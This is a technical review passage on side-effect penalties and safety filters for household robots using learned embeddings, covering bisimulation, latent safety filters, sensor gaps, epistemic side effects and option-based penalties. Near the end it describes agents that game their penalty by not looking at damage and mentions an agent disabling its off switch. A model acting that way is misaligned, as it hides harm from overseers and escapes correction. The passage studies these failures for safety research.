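Toso and colleagues add an objective that trains the encoder so that a whole sequence of actions can be recovered from the embeddings at its start and end. The change in speed is enough to recover a single push of the tray, but with two pushes it gives one equation with two unknowns, so the encoder must also record the tilt. They prove that, for linear systems and sufficiently varied actions, the encoder must keep everything the actions can change within the chosen number of steps if the actions are to be recovered exactly.

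This result may not ensure that an embedding records a crack the robot makes in a vase, because a vase does not behave like a linear system. It stays whole under small forces and breaks under a large one. If the robot rarely cracked anything in training, the data do little to make the network record cracks. A real network also never recovers every action exactly. When the arm's position already reveals nearly everything about the action, recording the crack as well improves the score very little.

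Dropping whatever the robot can't affect can also remove information needed to choose actions and judge their harm. *Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a self-driving car. An earlier method keeps the variables that the car's actions can change, plus those that alter the effects of these actions. It drops the traffic light, so the car cannot obey it. The car doesn't change the light, so a side-effect penalty need not count the light's changes, but the harm in crossing a junction depends on whether the light is red. Similarly, leaving a window open is harmless in dry weather but may ruin the floor in rain. If the embedding leaves out the weather, the robot gets the same penalty in both cases.

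### The same distance as a reward

Some researchers already compute the change in an action-predicting embedding, but they reward it. Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, train agents to find their way through mazes in which the task reward is so rare that ordinary trial and error fails. Their agents receive a bonus at each step:

bonus = ‖φ(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ)‖ / √N

Here φ(sₜ) is the embedding at step t, the double bars denote the Euclidean distance, and N is the number of times the agent has visited the new state in this episode. Dividing by √N reduces the reward for going back and forth between two very different states.

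In one type of maze, opening a door earned an average bonus of 0.0490, moving forward 0.0181, and turning left or right 0.0071. Two other exploration bonuses gave about the same amount for all three actions. Agents with the new bonus also solved some mazes in which agents using the other methods earned no reward.

Negating this bonus and removing the division by √N turns it into a side-effect penalty whose baseline is the previous state. The division has to be removed because it would make the penalty smaller on the second and third visits to a damaged state than on the first. The penalty for opening a door would be about seven times the penalty for turning around. This is an improvement on comparing camera images, where turning changes nearly every pixel.

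Raileanu and Rocktäschel train the embedding separately from the reward so that an agent cannot increase its bonus by spreading the embeddings further apart. A side-effect penalty also needs a separately trained embedding, because if the reward could alter the encoder, the agent could avoid every penalty by giving all observations the same embedding.

The distance between embeddings doesn't depend on whether a designer wants doors open or shut. Raileanu and Rocktäschel list distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact as future work. Their bonus measures how much an agent has affected its surroundings, at least in mazes with few objects, but someone must still decide which effects to encourage.

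### Predicting the task reward

An encoder can also learn to keep only what matters for the task, an idea that bisimulation makes precise. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same immediate reward in both and leads to the same groups of bisimilar states with the same probabilities. An agent that takes the same actions from either state therefore has the same probability of earning any given sequence of rewards.

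A bisimulation metric turns this yes-or-no relation into a distance:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over actions a of [(1 − c) · |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c · W(s₁, s₂, a)]

R is the immediate reward, and c, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets the weight of the future. W is the Wasserstein, or "earth mover's", distance between the two probability distributions over next states. It is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, counting each amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. That distance is measured by d, so d is defined in terms of itself.

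Suppose the reward depends only on the mug, and the condition of the vase never affects the mug. Let D be the largest distance between two kitchens that are identical except for the vase. Two such kitchens have equal rewards, so the term with R is zero. After any action, they differ at most in the vase, so W is at most D. Therefore D ≤ c · D, and because c is less than 1, D must be 0. A penalty on this distance therefore gives a cracked vase the same score as a whole one.

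In *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020) train encoders so that the distance between two embeddings approximates a bisimulation metric. The metric is defined in terms of itself, so training uses the network's current predictions to estimate the term for future states. They also show that ideal bisimulation keeps exactly the causal ancestors of the reward, the variables that affect it directly or indirectly.

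In tests with plain backgrounds, a reconstruction method generally did best, but when videos played behind a simulated robot, the bisimulation method did substantially better. On a simulated highway, the bisimulation agent drove an average of 179 metres, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the images and 107 for another method. The reward penalised the force of collisions, so the embedding recorded obstacles, but it grouped similar scenes together whether the obstacle was a dark wall, a bright car or a truck. The car's owner would probably want a side-effect penalty to distinguish between these obstacles.

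The group describes a similar loss of information for a robot trained to walk. Its embedding should also work for running, which depends on the same factors, but not for picking up objects, because the embedding ignores them. A side-effect penalty based on this embedding may therefore miss objects that the robot knocks over on its way.

This suggests that an embedding trained on the task reward drops side effects by design:

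1. The encoder keeps only what affects the task reward, now or later.
2. The task reward leaves out the side effects that the penalty is supposed to prevent. (Otherwise the penalty would be unnecessary.)
3. A penalty on an embedding cannot register a change that the embedding leaves out.

The penalty therefore misses the changes it is meant to discourage, which are side effects that don't affect the task. The embedding does keep side effects that affect the task, such as a fallen chair that blocks the way to the shelf, but the robot needs the penalty least for these, because knocking over the chair would already lose it task reward.

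The claim about the encoder is exactly true only for a perfect bisimulation. A trained network may keep some information about the vase by accident, though a designer can hardly rely on that. The number of tasks also matters. If the robot sometimes has to put flowers in the vase or fetch frozen peas, the vase and the freezer plug affect some reward, and an encoder trained on all the tasks together should keep information about both. Wang and colleagues instead derive a separate, minimal description for each task, which saves training time but would leave even less information for computing a penalty.

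The table shows how each objective would probably handle the changes in the test kitchen, assuming a short embedding and a reward that depends only on the mug.

| Change | Rebuilding the image | Predicting the robot's action | Predicting the mug reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cloud | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
| B: cereal box slides | Keeps it | Keeps it if the robot often pushed boxes in training | Drops it, unless the box gets in the way |
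| C: vase cracks | Likely to drop it | Keeps it only if it helps to identify the action | Drops it |
| D: plug comes out | Likely to drop it | As for the vase | Drops it |
| E: keys go into drawer | Likely to drop it | As for the vase | Drops it |
| F: juice on board | Cannot keep it, because it is invisible | Cannot keep it | Cannot keep it |

### Adding safety labels

An encoder trained on the task reward can also learn to predict whether a person or program would label recorded actions as safe or unsafe. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports a benefit from a similar approach in experiments where a robot had to keep a cart on a track. The fiber defect measures how much safety can vary among states that share an embedding. Training the encoder to predict safety as well reduced the estimated defect more than tenfold. A usable safety margin then existed for 29 of 30 encoders, compared with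 none of the 29 trained without safety prediction.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, found that much depends on where the labels enter the training. They studied safety filters, which can overrule a proposed action. A planner steers a simulated ball through a U-shaped maze with one extra block in a random place. The robot's own sensors measure the ball's position and velocity, but the block appears only in the camera images. Each action consists of five pushes, and if the filter rejects an action, the ball brakes. An action counts as a hazard if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards. The data came from 3,000 episodes of random actions, about 17% of which were hazards.

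The group compared three designs:

- **Planner embedding.** The world model learns without safety labels, by predicting the next embedding and the actions, as Toso and colleagues propose. A small classifier then learns to recognize hazards from its 192 numbers.
- **Jointly trained embedding.** This is the same world model, but predicting the safety labels is part of its training.
- **Safety embedding.** The world model stays as it was, and a separate encoder learns from the safety labels alone. It produces 20 numbers, including the ball's position and velocity.

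### Overlap and its proof

Mootz and colleagues compared the embeddings by measuring how often each one groups safe actions with hazards. Two recorded images almost never get the same embedding, so they sorted the embeddings into 100 groups of similar ones and the actions into 9 groups. Each pairing of an embedding group with an action group is a cell. A transition is one recorded action and its outcome, and the overlap is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a hazard.

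Suppose there are four cells:

| Cell | Safe transitions | Hazards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 | 0 |

Cells 2 and 3 contain hazards, and together they hold 50 of the 100 safe transitions, so the overlap is 0.5. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse everything in these two cells to avoid accepting any hazard, including half of all safe transitions.

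In general, let cell j hold aⱼ safe transitions and bⱼ hazards. A filter that accepts no hazard must refuse every cell where bⱼ is at least 1, so the number of safe transitions it refuses is at least the sum of aⱼ over those cells. Dividing this sum by the total number of safe transitions gives the overlap, so no such filter can refuse a smaller share of them. A filter that refuses those cells and no others refuses exactly this share, so the limit cannot be improved.

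The overlap depends on how finely the embeddings are divided. It would be 0 if every transition had its own cell and 1 if all transitions shared a single cell. The overlap also does not reflect how many hazards a cell holds. In the example, a filter allowed to accept one hazard in ten could accept everything in cell 2, and would then reject only 20% of the safe transitions.

### Results in the maze

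For a fairer test, the group also built a filter without cells on each embedding. It gives every action a danger score and refuses any action that scores above a threshold. The group used the scores of hazards kept out of training to set the threshold low enough that a new hazard of the same kind has at most a 2% chance of getting through. This method, conformal calibration, works for any embedding and even with a bad classifier, although a bad classifier will usually refuse more safe actions.

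They also made 600 pairs of scenes. Both scenes in a pair have the same ball, goal and action, but the block is in a different place, which makes the action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other.

| | Planner embedding | Jointly trained embedding | Safety embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Scene pairs that fall into one cell | 100% | 98% | 9% |
| Scene pairs on which the filter decides correctly for both scenes | 0% | 10% | 86% |
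| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| All hazards accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Hazards due to the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Goals reached, where reachable | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The planner embedding had lost information about the block, although the block was clearly visible in the images. Its filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, rejecting the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in the other 116. This fits the theory about predicting actions, since the ball cannot move the block, just as the car cannot change the traffic light. Adding safety labels when training the world model helped only slightly. The separate encoder retained information about the block.

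The overall rate of accepted hazards did not show this difference. All three filters let through about 2% of hazards, as intended, but the filter on the planner embedding let through 15.3% of the hazards caused by the block. It offset these by letting through fewer of the hazards caused by the walls. A guarantee about the average hazard rate can therefore hold even if the robot cannot detect one kind of hazard at all.

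Without any filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The filter on the safety embedding reduced these shares to 6% and 1%. The other two filters reduced wall contact to 1% of episodes or fewer, but they halted the planner in more than 60% of the episodes with a reachable goal.

The safety embedding has a large, easily interpreted advantage on the scene pairs. The figures for refused safe actions are harder to interpret because they also depend on how well the small classifier learned. The same classifier still refused 25.9% of safe actions when it was given the full state, including the block's position, which is more than it refused with the safety embedding. If the filters may accept 20% of hazards instead of 2%, the three designs refuse about the same share of safe actions. The ranking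 by overlap was more stable, and the safety embedding also ranked best with 50 or 200 groups of embeddings.

The comparison does not show that joint training must fail. Mootz and colleagues tested one maze and one world model, and trained the planner and joint embeddings only once each. The safety encoder also used a different type of neural network from the other two. The safety labels had a weight of one in the joint training, and a higher weight might have preserved more of the block. The experiments with the cart suggest that adding safety to the training can help a lot in other settings.

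### From a filter to a penalty

A safety filter accepts or refuses an action, and a side-effect penalty subtracts points for a change. Both work from the embedding, so neither can distinguish two scenes with the same embedding.

The scene pairs also directly test a penalty, because the two scenes in each pair differ only in the location of one object. Mootz and colleagues measured the distance between the two scenes' embeddings as a percentage of the typical distance between scenes from different pairs. The median was about 0.001% for the planner embedding, 1.1% for the jointly trained embedding and 88% for the safety embedding. If a robot moved the block from one place to the other, a penalty on the planner embedding would be negligible at any practical value of λ.

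The overlap applies less exactly to penalties. If each cell has a single penalty, set high enough to deter every hazard, it also deters all the safe transitions in the same cells. In the four-cell example, this would over-penalize half of the safe transitions. But a penalty does not have to deter everything, because a large enough task reward can outweigh it. The designer could also set each cell's penalty to its average harm, as with the crack and the shadow. That would barely discourage the safe transitions in cell 2 but would be far too low for the one hazard there.

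A more basic limit of safety labels, as a reply to the argument about reward-trained embeddings, is that they only train the encoder to keep information that predicts the labelled harms. In the maze, the labels covered contact with walls and the block, so the safety encoder learned to keep what predicts such contact. In a kitchen, someone would have to label cracked vases, loose plugs and misplaced keys, which brings back the list of harms that a side-effect penalty was meant to replace. Labelling examples may still be easier than writing rules, since a person can recognize a broken vase without defining "broken".

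### Showing the robot a forbidden outcome

The system by Agrawal and colleagues lets a user add a forbidden outcome after training by giving the robot a picture of it. The encoder turns the picture into an embedding, and the robot compares this with the embedding of its current situation using cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

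The raw embeddings were unsuitable for this, so the group trained a small network, the projector, to convert them. It learned from pairs of images of known similarity. In a simulation with a car on a 3-by-3-metre square, the target similarity decreased with the distance between the car's positions in the two images. The group then used labelled pairs to set a threshold for how similar a situation must be to count as forbidden.

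The filter is trained on what a world model predicts will happen next, with random images from the model's training data treated as forbidden outcomes. It learns to estimate how close the robot would come to such an outcome even if the robot did its best to avoid it. If that is too close, the filter replaces the robot's action with a safer one. Because the forbidden images vary during training, the same filter can work with many different pictures.

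The group tested this on 50 pictures in the car simulation, where they could calculate which states were safe. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe and unsafe states, was 94.2% with the projector and 75.5% without it. Guessing would give 50%. A filter made for a single forbidden area reached 96.5%, so the flexibility lowered accuracy by only 2.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that raw distances in an embedding can be misleading, and that people can correct them if they have suitable labels.

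Because the projector had learned to compare positions, it also lost information about the direction the car was facing. With only the projected embeddings as input to the filter, the safety policy kept the car out of the forbidden area in 50.4% of attempts, compared with 92.4% for the normal version, which also uses the original embeddings.

In one test, a person remotely controlled a real robot arm to sweep chocolates across a table with a brush. A user could forbid any area by showing the robot an image of chocolates there, and the filter intervened when the chocolates came close. It also recognized a forbidden area that lay between two areas with their own separate filters, which none of the separate filters detected.

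For the test kitchen, a user could in principle show the robot a picture of the cracked vase. But a picture shows everything in view, including the light and the position of the mug, and the projector determines which of these details count. In the sweeping test, the group calculated the similarity labels from object positions. A projector trained that way would rate a whole vase and a cracked vase in the same place as nearly identical, so the picture would make any vase in that place forbidden, cracked or not. To forbid the crack itself, someone would have to supply image pairs labelled by damage. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs many labels and that they tested it only with forbidden images of the kind the world model had seen in training. A robot that had never seen a cracked vase in training might therefore fail to recognize one, even with a picture.

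## Harms the robot's sensors do not show

In the maze tests, a separate encoder recovered the block that the planner embedding had lost, but no encoder could have recovered a perfectly transparent block. Mootz and colleagues point out that a second encoder can't recover information that the sensors never captured. Object lists and scene graphs have the same limit. Adding the word "contaminated" to a vocabulary does not help if nothing in the observations indicates when to use it.

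An observation can include everything the sensors have recorded so far, and a longer record may let the robot distinguish states that look the same in a single picture. The chopping board in the test kitchen looks clean, but a recording might show the gripper touching raw chicken and then the board. A robot that keeps the recording and has some model of how bacteria spread could infer that the board is contaminated.

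### Melting wax and pouring rice

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy found in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) that missing sensor information can make a real robot arm unsafe. They describe two kinds of failure. In an estimation gap, the robot's observations do not reveal whether something is already unsafe. In a prediction gap, the robot can recognize a harm once it has happened but cannot reliably foresee it.

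The group had the arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate to create an estimation gap. The wax was not supposed to get hotter than 72 °C. A colour camera and a thermal camera on the arm's wrist recorded 180 practice runs, in which a person moved the pan up and down by remote control. The group trained one world model on the colour images alone and another on both kinds of image, then trained a safety filter with each. The robot's original plan was to leave the pan on the hotplate, so the filter had to overrule it and lift the pan in time.

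The filter with both cameras did this in all 20 trials, while the colour-only filter failed in 85% of them. On average, the colour-only filter overruled the plan well before the limit, so late intervention was not the main problem. But it usually left the pan where it was instead. In one recorded example, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating.

To test the prediction gap, the group had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or filled with rice. The camera shows spilled grains but not what is in the bottle. A touch sensor on the gripper gives some indication of whether the bottle is full. The training data were 650 recordings, half of them with an empty bottle. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the group let the robot spill the rice and checked what each world model had predicted. The colour-only model had put the chance of a spill below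 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused one, while the model with touch made this mistake once.

Unplugging the freezer in the test kitchen does no harm if the freezer is empty, but the closed door hides the contents. A robot that has never seen inside has to give the same penalty for unplugging a full freezer as for unplugging an empty one.

### How much an observation reveals

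Kim and colleagues propose a test that can find an estimation gap before anyone deploys the robot. It uses mutual information, the quantity that Clio uses to group objects. Let Y be the label "safe" or "unsafe", and X the observation:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty after seeing it. Their difference divided by H(Y) is the fraction of the uncertainty that the observation removes, from 0 to 1. This fraction is hard to calculate exactly, so the group trained a simple classifier on the encoder's output and measured how much its predicted probabilities reduced the uncertainty. The result is a lower bound because a better classifier might extract more information from the same observation.

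| Task and sensor | Share of uncertainty removed | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, colour | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, thermal | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, colour | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

The colour camera's 87% accuracy on the wax task makes it look better than it is, because the wax is safe most of the time. In another of the group's tests on this task, only about 10% of the recorded sequences were unsafe. At that rate, a program that always answers "safe" is right 90% of the time but removes no uncertainty. Its balanced accuracy is only 50%, and the colour camera's is not much higher, at 63%. A designer who checked balanced accuracy would probably have noticed the problem without calculating mutual information.

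The classifier works from the encoder's output, so a low score could mean that either the camera or the encoder lost the information. In the maze, the planner embedding would probably score low for hazards caused by the block, even though the block was in the images. For the wax, there is some evidence that the camera lost the information. Another encoder, which the group trained to reproduce the thermal images from the colour images, scored only 0.15. The wax figures rest on little data, since the final evaluation used only four of the 40 recordings.

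The test also cannot detect prediction gaps. The colour camera scores 0.962 in the rice task because the label only records whether a spill has already happened. To look for prediction gaps, the group had the world models predict 16 steps ahead and compared the predicted outcomes with the real ones. Overall accuracy hardly differed, at 98.2% for the colour-only model and 98.5% for the model with touch. The gap was clear only in the cases where the two models disagreed, and the model with touch was right in about three quarters of those.

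### What the remedies cost

The encoder that learned to reproduce thermal images was part of a remedy for estimation gaps. The world model receives only colour images, but it is also trained to predict thermal images. With a filter based on this model, the robot lifted the pan in all 20 trials without a thermal camera. The colour images still showed little about the temperature, but the model had probably learned that lifting the pan reduces the danger and leaving it in place does not.

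Without the temperature, however, the new filter could not time its interventions well. The limit of 72 °C corresponds to 0.75 on the brightness scale of the thermal images. The filter with both cameras intervened at 0.695 on average, while the new filter intervened at 0.522, with almost three times the spread. If brightness rises evenly with temperature, these averages are about 71 °C and 67 °C. The perfect lift rate is also easy to achieve, because a filter that always lifted the pan immediately would match it without ever melting any wax.

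To address the prediction gap, the group changed the threshold at which the robot stops pouring and kept the world model the same. They set the threshold by conformal calibration, as in the maze, using the 50 recorded spills, and aimed to let through about 12% of the actions that cause a spill. The colour-only model underestimated the chance of a spill so often that the robot had to stop whenever the predicted chance reached 2%. When the model also used touch, the threshold was 24%.

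They then ran each version 50 times with a full bottle and 50 times with an empty one. With the full bottle, both versions let the robot pour in 14% of trials, close to the target. With the empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the version with touch allowed 60% of pours and the colour-only version allowed 18%. The colour-only version treated full and empty bottles almost alike, so it prevented most spills only by preventing most harmless pours too. A side-effect penalty based on the same images would have the same problem, as in the example of the crack and the shadow that looked identical in a small image.

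### Contamination and damage out of view

The chicken juice on the chopping board creates an estimation gap, because the harm is already present and neither a colour camera nor a thermal one shows bacteria. The method from the wax task might help. During training, someone could swab the boards and label each recording with the laboratory result. The robot could then learn that touching a board after touching raw meat is risky. It would also have to treat boards that stayed clean as risky, as the filter without a thermal camera did with wax that was still cool.

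Suppose instead that the crack in the vase is on the side facing the wall. The robot could see the crack if it moved its camera, so its own actions partly determine which harms its sensors detect. Inspecting everything takes too long. At 10 seconds for each of 40 objects, the robot would spend almost seven minutes checking the kitchen after shelving one mug. It could check only the objects its arm had come near, but it would then miss a plug that the arm had pulled out by catching the cable a metre away.

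### Harm that comes later

The food in the freezer thaws only after the robot has finished, so a penalty for thawing it requires an inaction rollout. Naiff and Goel point out that the simulated period must be long enough to include delayed effects. If the food takes four hours to thaw and the simulation covers only one, the penalty for thawing is zero. Learned world models are usually accurate only over short periods. When training their wax filter, Kim and colleagues limited predictions to about five seconds (16 steps at three steps per second), partly to keep them stable. At that rate, four hours would take 43,200 steps. A model with one step every ten minutes would need only 24, but it would have to predict temperatures instead of arm movements.

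Discounting can also shrink the penalty. In one of the deviation measures used by Krakovna and colleagues, the comparison k steps into the simulation has weight (1 − γ)γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. A lasting change that begins after K steps has a total weight of γᴷ. With γ = 0.99 and one step per minute, the penalty for food that thaws after four hours is about 9% of what it would be if the food thawed immediately. With one step per second, the penalty is almost zero.

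An inaction rollout also assumes that the robot does nothing after its current action. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent simulated this way can jump but cannot prepare for its landing. Similarly, a robot that unplugs the freezer for one minute to clean behind it would be penalized for thawing food that it was never going to let thaw. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the robot's current policy instead, which would include plugging the freezer back in. The penalty is then only as reliable as the robot's prediction of its own behavior. If something interrupts the robot before it plugs the freezer back in, the food thaws, and the penalty will not have included that harm.

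### What people know

Suppose a robot moves someone's keys from the counter to a drawer. The keys are undamaged, and the owner could reach them in seconds if they knew where to look, but they still believe the keys are on the counter. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2023), in *Epistemic Side Effects*, define an epistemic effect as a change that a sequence of actions causes to agents' knowledge or beliefs. It is a side effect if the objective did not explicitly specify it. They count a belief as knowledge only if it is true, so people can lose knowledge without changing their minds. The owner loses knowledge in this way because the robot made their belief false by moving the keys.

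An epistemic side effect can also leave a person not knowing something, such as a password that someone else has changed, or give them a true belief that does harm, such as news of their own surprise party.

Klassen and colleagues discourage such effects by adding a term to the robot's reward when it finishes its task. The term is proportional to V(h, s), the total reward a person can expect from then on, where s is the state in which the robot leaves the kitchen and h is everything the person has observed. The person chooses which cupboard to open first based on h, but what is in each cupboard depends on s.

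The group tested this in a small gridworld kitchen. A robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from a cupboard on the right, cooks a meal and puts everything away. A person who has not watched the robot then comes in to fetch something. The person cannot see into closed cupboards. The robot and the person each lose 1 point for every action they take, so the person loses more points in a longer search. The table shows how many extra points the person lost because of the robot's actions.

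| Situation | Ordinary robot | Robot that assumes the person sees everything | Robot that considers what the person has observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person needs the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The person needs the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The person needs the dishes but checks only one cupboard | Never finishes | 0 | 0 |
| A sign warns of a wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| A cupboard contains expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

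The ordinary robot put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. The robot that assumed full visibility used the right-hand cupboard, which would have been closer for someone who knew where things were. Only the third robot put each item back where the person expected it, which lowered its own score by 4 points. It also walked around the wet-floor sign, while the others knocked it over and the person slipped. In the last test, the other robots left a cupboard open. The person saw the food inside, correctly concluded that there was something to eat, and fell ill after eating it.

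These results show that the idea can work when the robot has the right information, but Klassen and colleagues supplied most of that information. They gave the robot access to the full state, specified what the person could see, and wrote the person's possible behaviors by hand. The method also penalizes a false belief only if it leaves the person worse off. Klassen and colleagues add that real people forget things and fail to draw conclusions, which makes their beliefs hard to model.

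A scene graph records the same two changes whether the owner watched the robot put the keys in the drawer or was out. The term V(h, s) differs between these cases, because an owner who was watching only has to open the drawer. The robot could tell the owner where the keys are, which would remove most of the harm without moving any object.

### The incentive not to look

If the robot calculates its penalty from what its camera shows, it can reduce the penalty by not looking. In an early example from Amodei and colleagues, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may close its eyes.

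Suppose a robot's arm has bumped a vase, the chance of a crack is 30%, and the robot loses 5 points if its camera shows a crack. If the robot turns its camera to check, it loses 1.5 points on average, but it loses nothing if it looks elsewhere. A robot that learns by trial and error could learn to look elsewhere without anything like an intention to deceive.

Kim and colleagues produced a version of this failure in a simulation. A vehicle starts inside a circular hot area, heats up while it is there, and cools down once it leaves. It is unsafe if its heat exceeds 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Thermal images always show the heat, but colour images show a burn only after the vehicle has left the hot area. A filter trained on both kinds of image drove the vehicle out before it overheated. A filter trained on colour images alone kept it in the hot area, where it overheated but the colour images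 never showed a burn.

The group built this example to show the problem, so it is not evidence of how often a real robot would behave this way. It also uses a safety filter instead of a penalty. But the filter failed even though the group had labelled the training data with the vehicle's true heat. The filter estimated danger from an embedding of the colour images, and the estimate stayed low while the burn was out of sight.

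The incentive to look away disappears if the penalty does not depend on the robot's own camera. In the simulated kitchens of Ni and colleagues, for example, looking away did not reduce the agents' penalty. But a robot that keeps learning in a real kitchen can calculate its penalty only from sensor readings.

### Memory, caution and extra sensors

One response is to give the robot a memory of objects that are out of view. If it sees that it has cracked a vase and then turns away, the crack stays in its record and the penalty still applies. But if it never checks the vase after bumping it, the record still describes the vase as whole and no penalty applies, so the robot still has an incentive not to look.

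The robot's memory of an object can also become misleading when the world changes unobserved, according to *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety problems in world models. If the owner moves the newspaper while the robot is in another room, the robot may later count the change as its own side effect. The survey found experiments on memory and on missing information, but none that showed such errors in deployed systems or linked them to actual harm.

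The robot can also base the penalty on probabilities. In the vase example, it would lose 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points without checking. If it checks, it has a 30% chance of losing 5 points, which is also 1.5 on average. Looking away therefore no longer helps, as long as the 30% estimate is accurate. A stricter rule is to treat the harm as certain until the robot has checked. The robot then loses 5 points if it doesn't look and 1.5 on average if it does, so it gains by checking whenever the check itself reduces its score by less than 3.5 points.

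Some safety filters already use caution of this kind. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warn that ordinary filters can confidently classify a risky situation as safe if it is unlike their training data. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares the world model's predicted embedding with the one computed from the current observation. It uses past errors to estimate a range of plausible deviations, and the filter assumes the worst case within that range. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) also plans for the worst case, and reports that this improved safety even when the only uncertainty came from missing information and an imperfect model.

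Comparing predictions with observations does not help with the chopping board. The robot predicts a clean-looking board and then sees one, so there is no error to make it more cautious. The kitchen also looks familiar, so a check for unusual situations would find nothing. Kim and colleagues call such cases "unknown unknowns", because a quantity missing from the training observations may have no place in the embedding, and a robot cannot be uncertain about something it does not represent. If the robot instead assumed the worst about everything out of sight, every closed cupboard would add to the penalty, and the robot might do nothing. This assumption is practical only if it is limited to things the robot's latest action could have affected, and identifying those things again requires a model of the hidden harm.

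An extra sensor can detect a particular harm that the robot's other sensors miss. The thermal camera did this for the wax, and a power meter on the freezer's socket would register a loose plug immediately. But somebody has to think of the harm before choosing the sensor, since a thermal camera does not show whether a bottle is full and a power meter does not detect bacteria. The training method from the wax task can reduce the expense, because only the robots that collect the training data need the extra sensor. The robots in people's homes can then use an ordinary camera, but they may interrupt harmless actions more often.

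## Measuring lost options instead of changed features

Nearly every penalty so far compares how things are with how they would have been, so someone has to choose which changes to record. We could instead penalize the robot for what it can no longer do. The robot can slide a cereal box back after moving it along the counter, but it cannot repair a cracked vase. If harmful changes are usually the ones that remove options, nobody needs to list them. Relative reachability applies this idea to the states the robot can still reach, and attainable utility preservation applies it to the goals the robot can still pursue.

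### Relative reachability

The simplest option-based penalty applies when the robot can no longer return to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues object that it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred, because either makes a return impossible. They tested this penalty in a gridworld where a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck, or take a slightly longer route and push it to the right. The push to the right isn't fully reversible either, because pushing the box back leaves the agent on the other side of it. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, and the agent took the shorter one.

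Relative reachability instead averages the losses over all states. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = the expected value of γᴺ if the agent heads for y as well as it can

where N is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is at most 1. With γ = 0.9, a state two steps away has a reachability of 0.81, and a state the agent can never reach has 0. The deviation measure is

d = (1 / number of states) · Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

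where the sum runs over every state s. The max means that only losses count.

One example is a kitchen with four states, in which the vase is whole or cracked and the cereal box is on the left or the right. Each change takes one step, and nobody can repair the vase. The baseline is a whole vase with the box on the left.

| State to reach | From the baseline | After sliding the box | After cracking the vase |
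|---|---|---|---|
| Whole, left | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Whole, right | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Cracked, left | 0.9 | 0.81 | 1 |
| Cracked, right | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average loss | | 0.0475 | 0.475 |

The crack scores ten times as much as the slide, even though nobody specified that vases matter. With γ = 1, only permanent losses count, so the slide scores 0 and the crack scores 0.5. In the box gridworld, pushing the box into the corner makes more states unreachable, and agents with this penalty took the longer route under all three baselines.

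The measure increases with the amount of damage, but each further breakage adds less. Suppose the kitchen has a hundred vases and γ is 1. Breaking the first vase puts half of all states out of reach, breaking the second brings the loss to three quarters, and the third to seven eighths. The loss never exceeds 1, so the loss from smashing all hundred is less than twice the loss from smashing one.

### Attainable utility preservation

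Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. The robot does not have to achieve these goals, but the penalty grows when an action changes how well it could. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the penalty for taking action a in state s is

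λ · (1/n) · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where n is the number of goals. Qᵢ is the total discounted reward the robot could expect on goal i if it took that action and then pursued goal i as well as possible. The table gives invented values for three goals.

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Slide the box | Crack the vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put flowers in the vase | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Stack the cereal boxes | 8 | 7.2 | 8 |
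| Wash the mugs | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Average change | | 0.27 | 3.33 |

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. An agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains can also discourage the agent from making useful changes.

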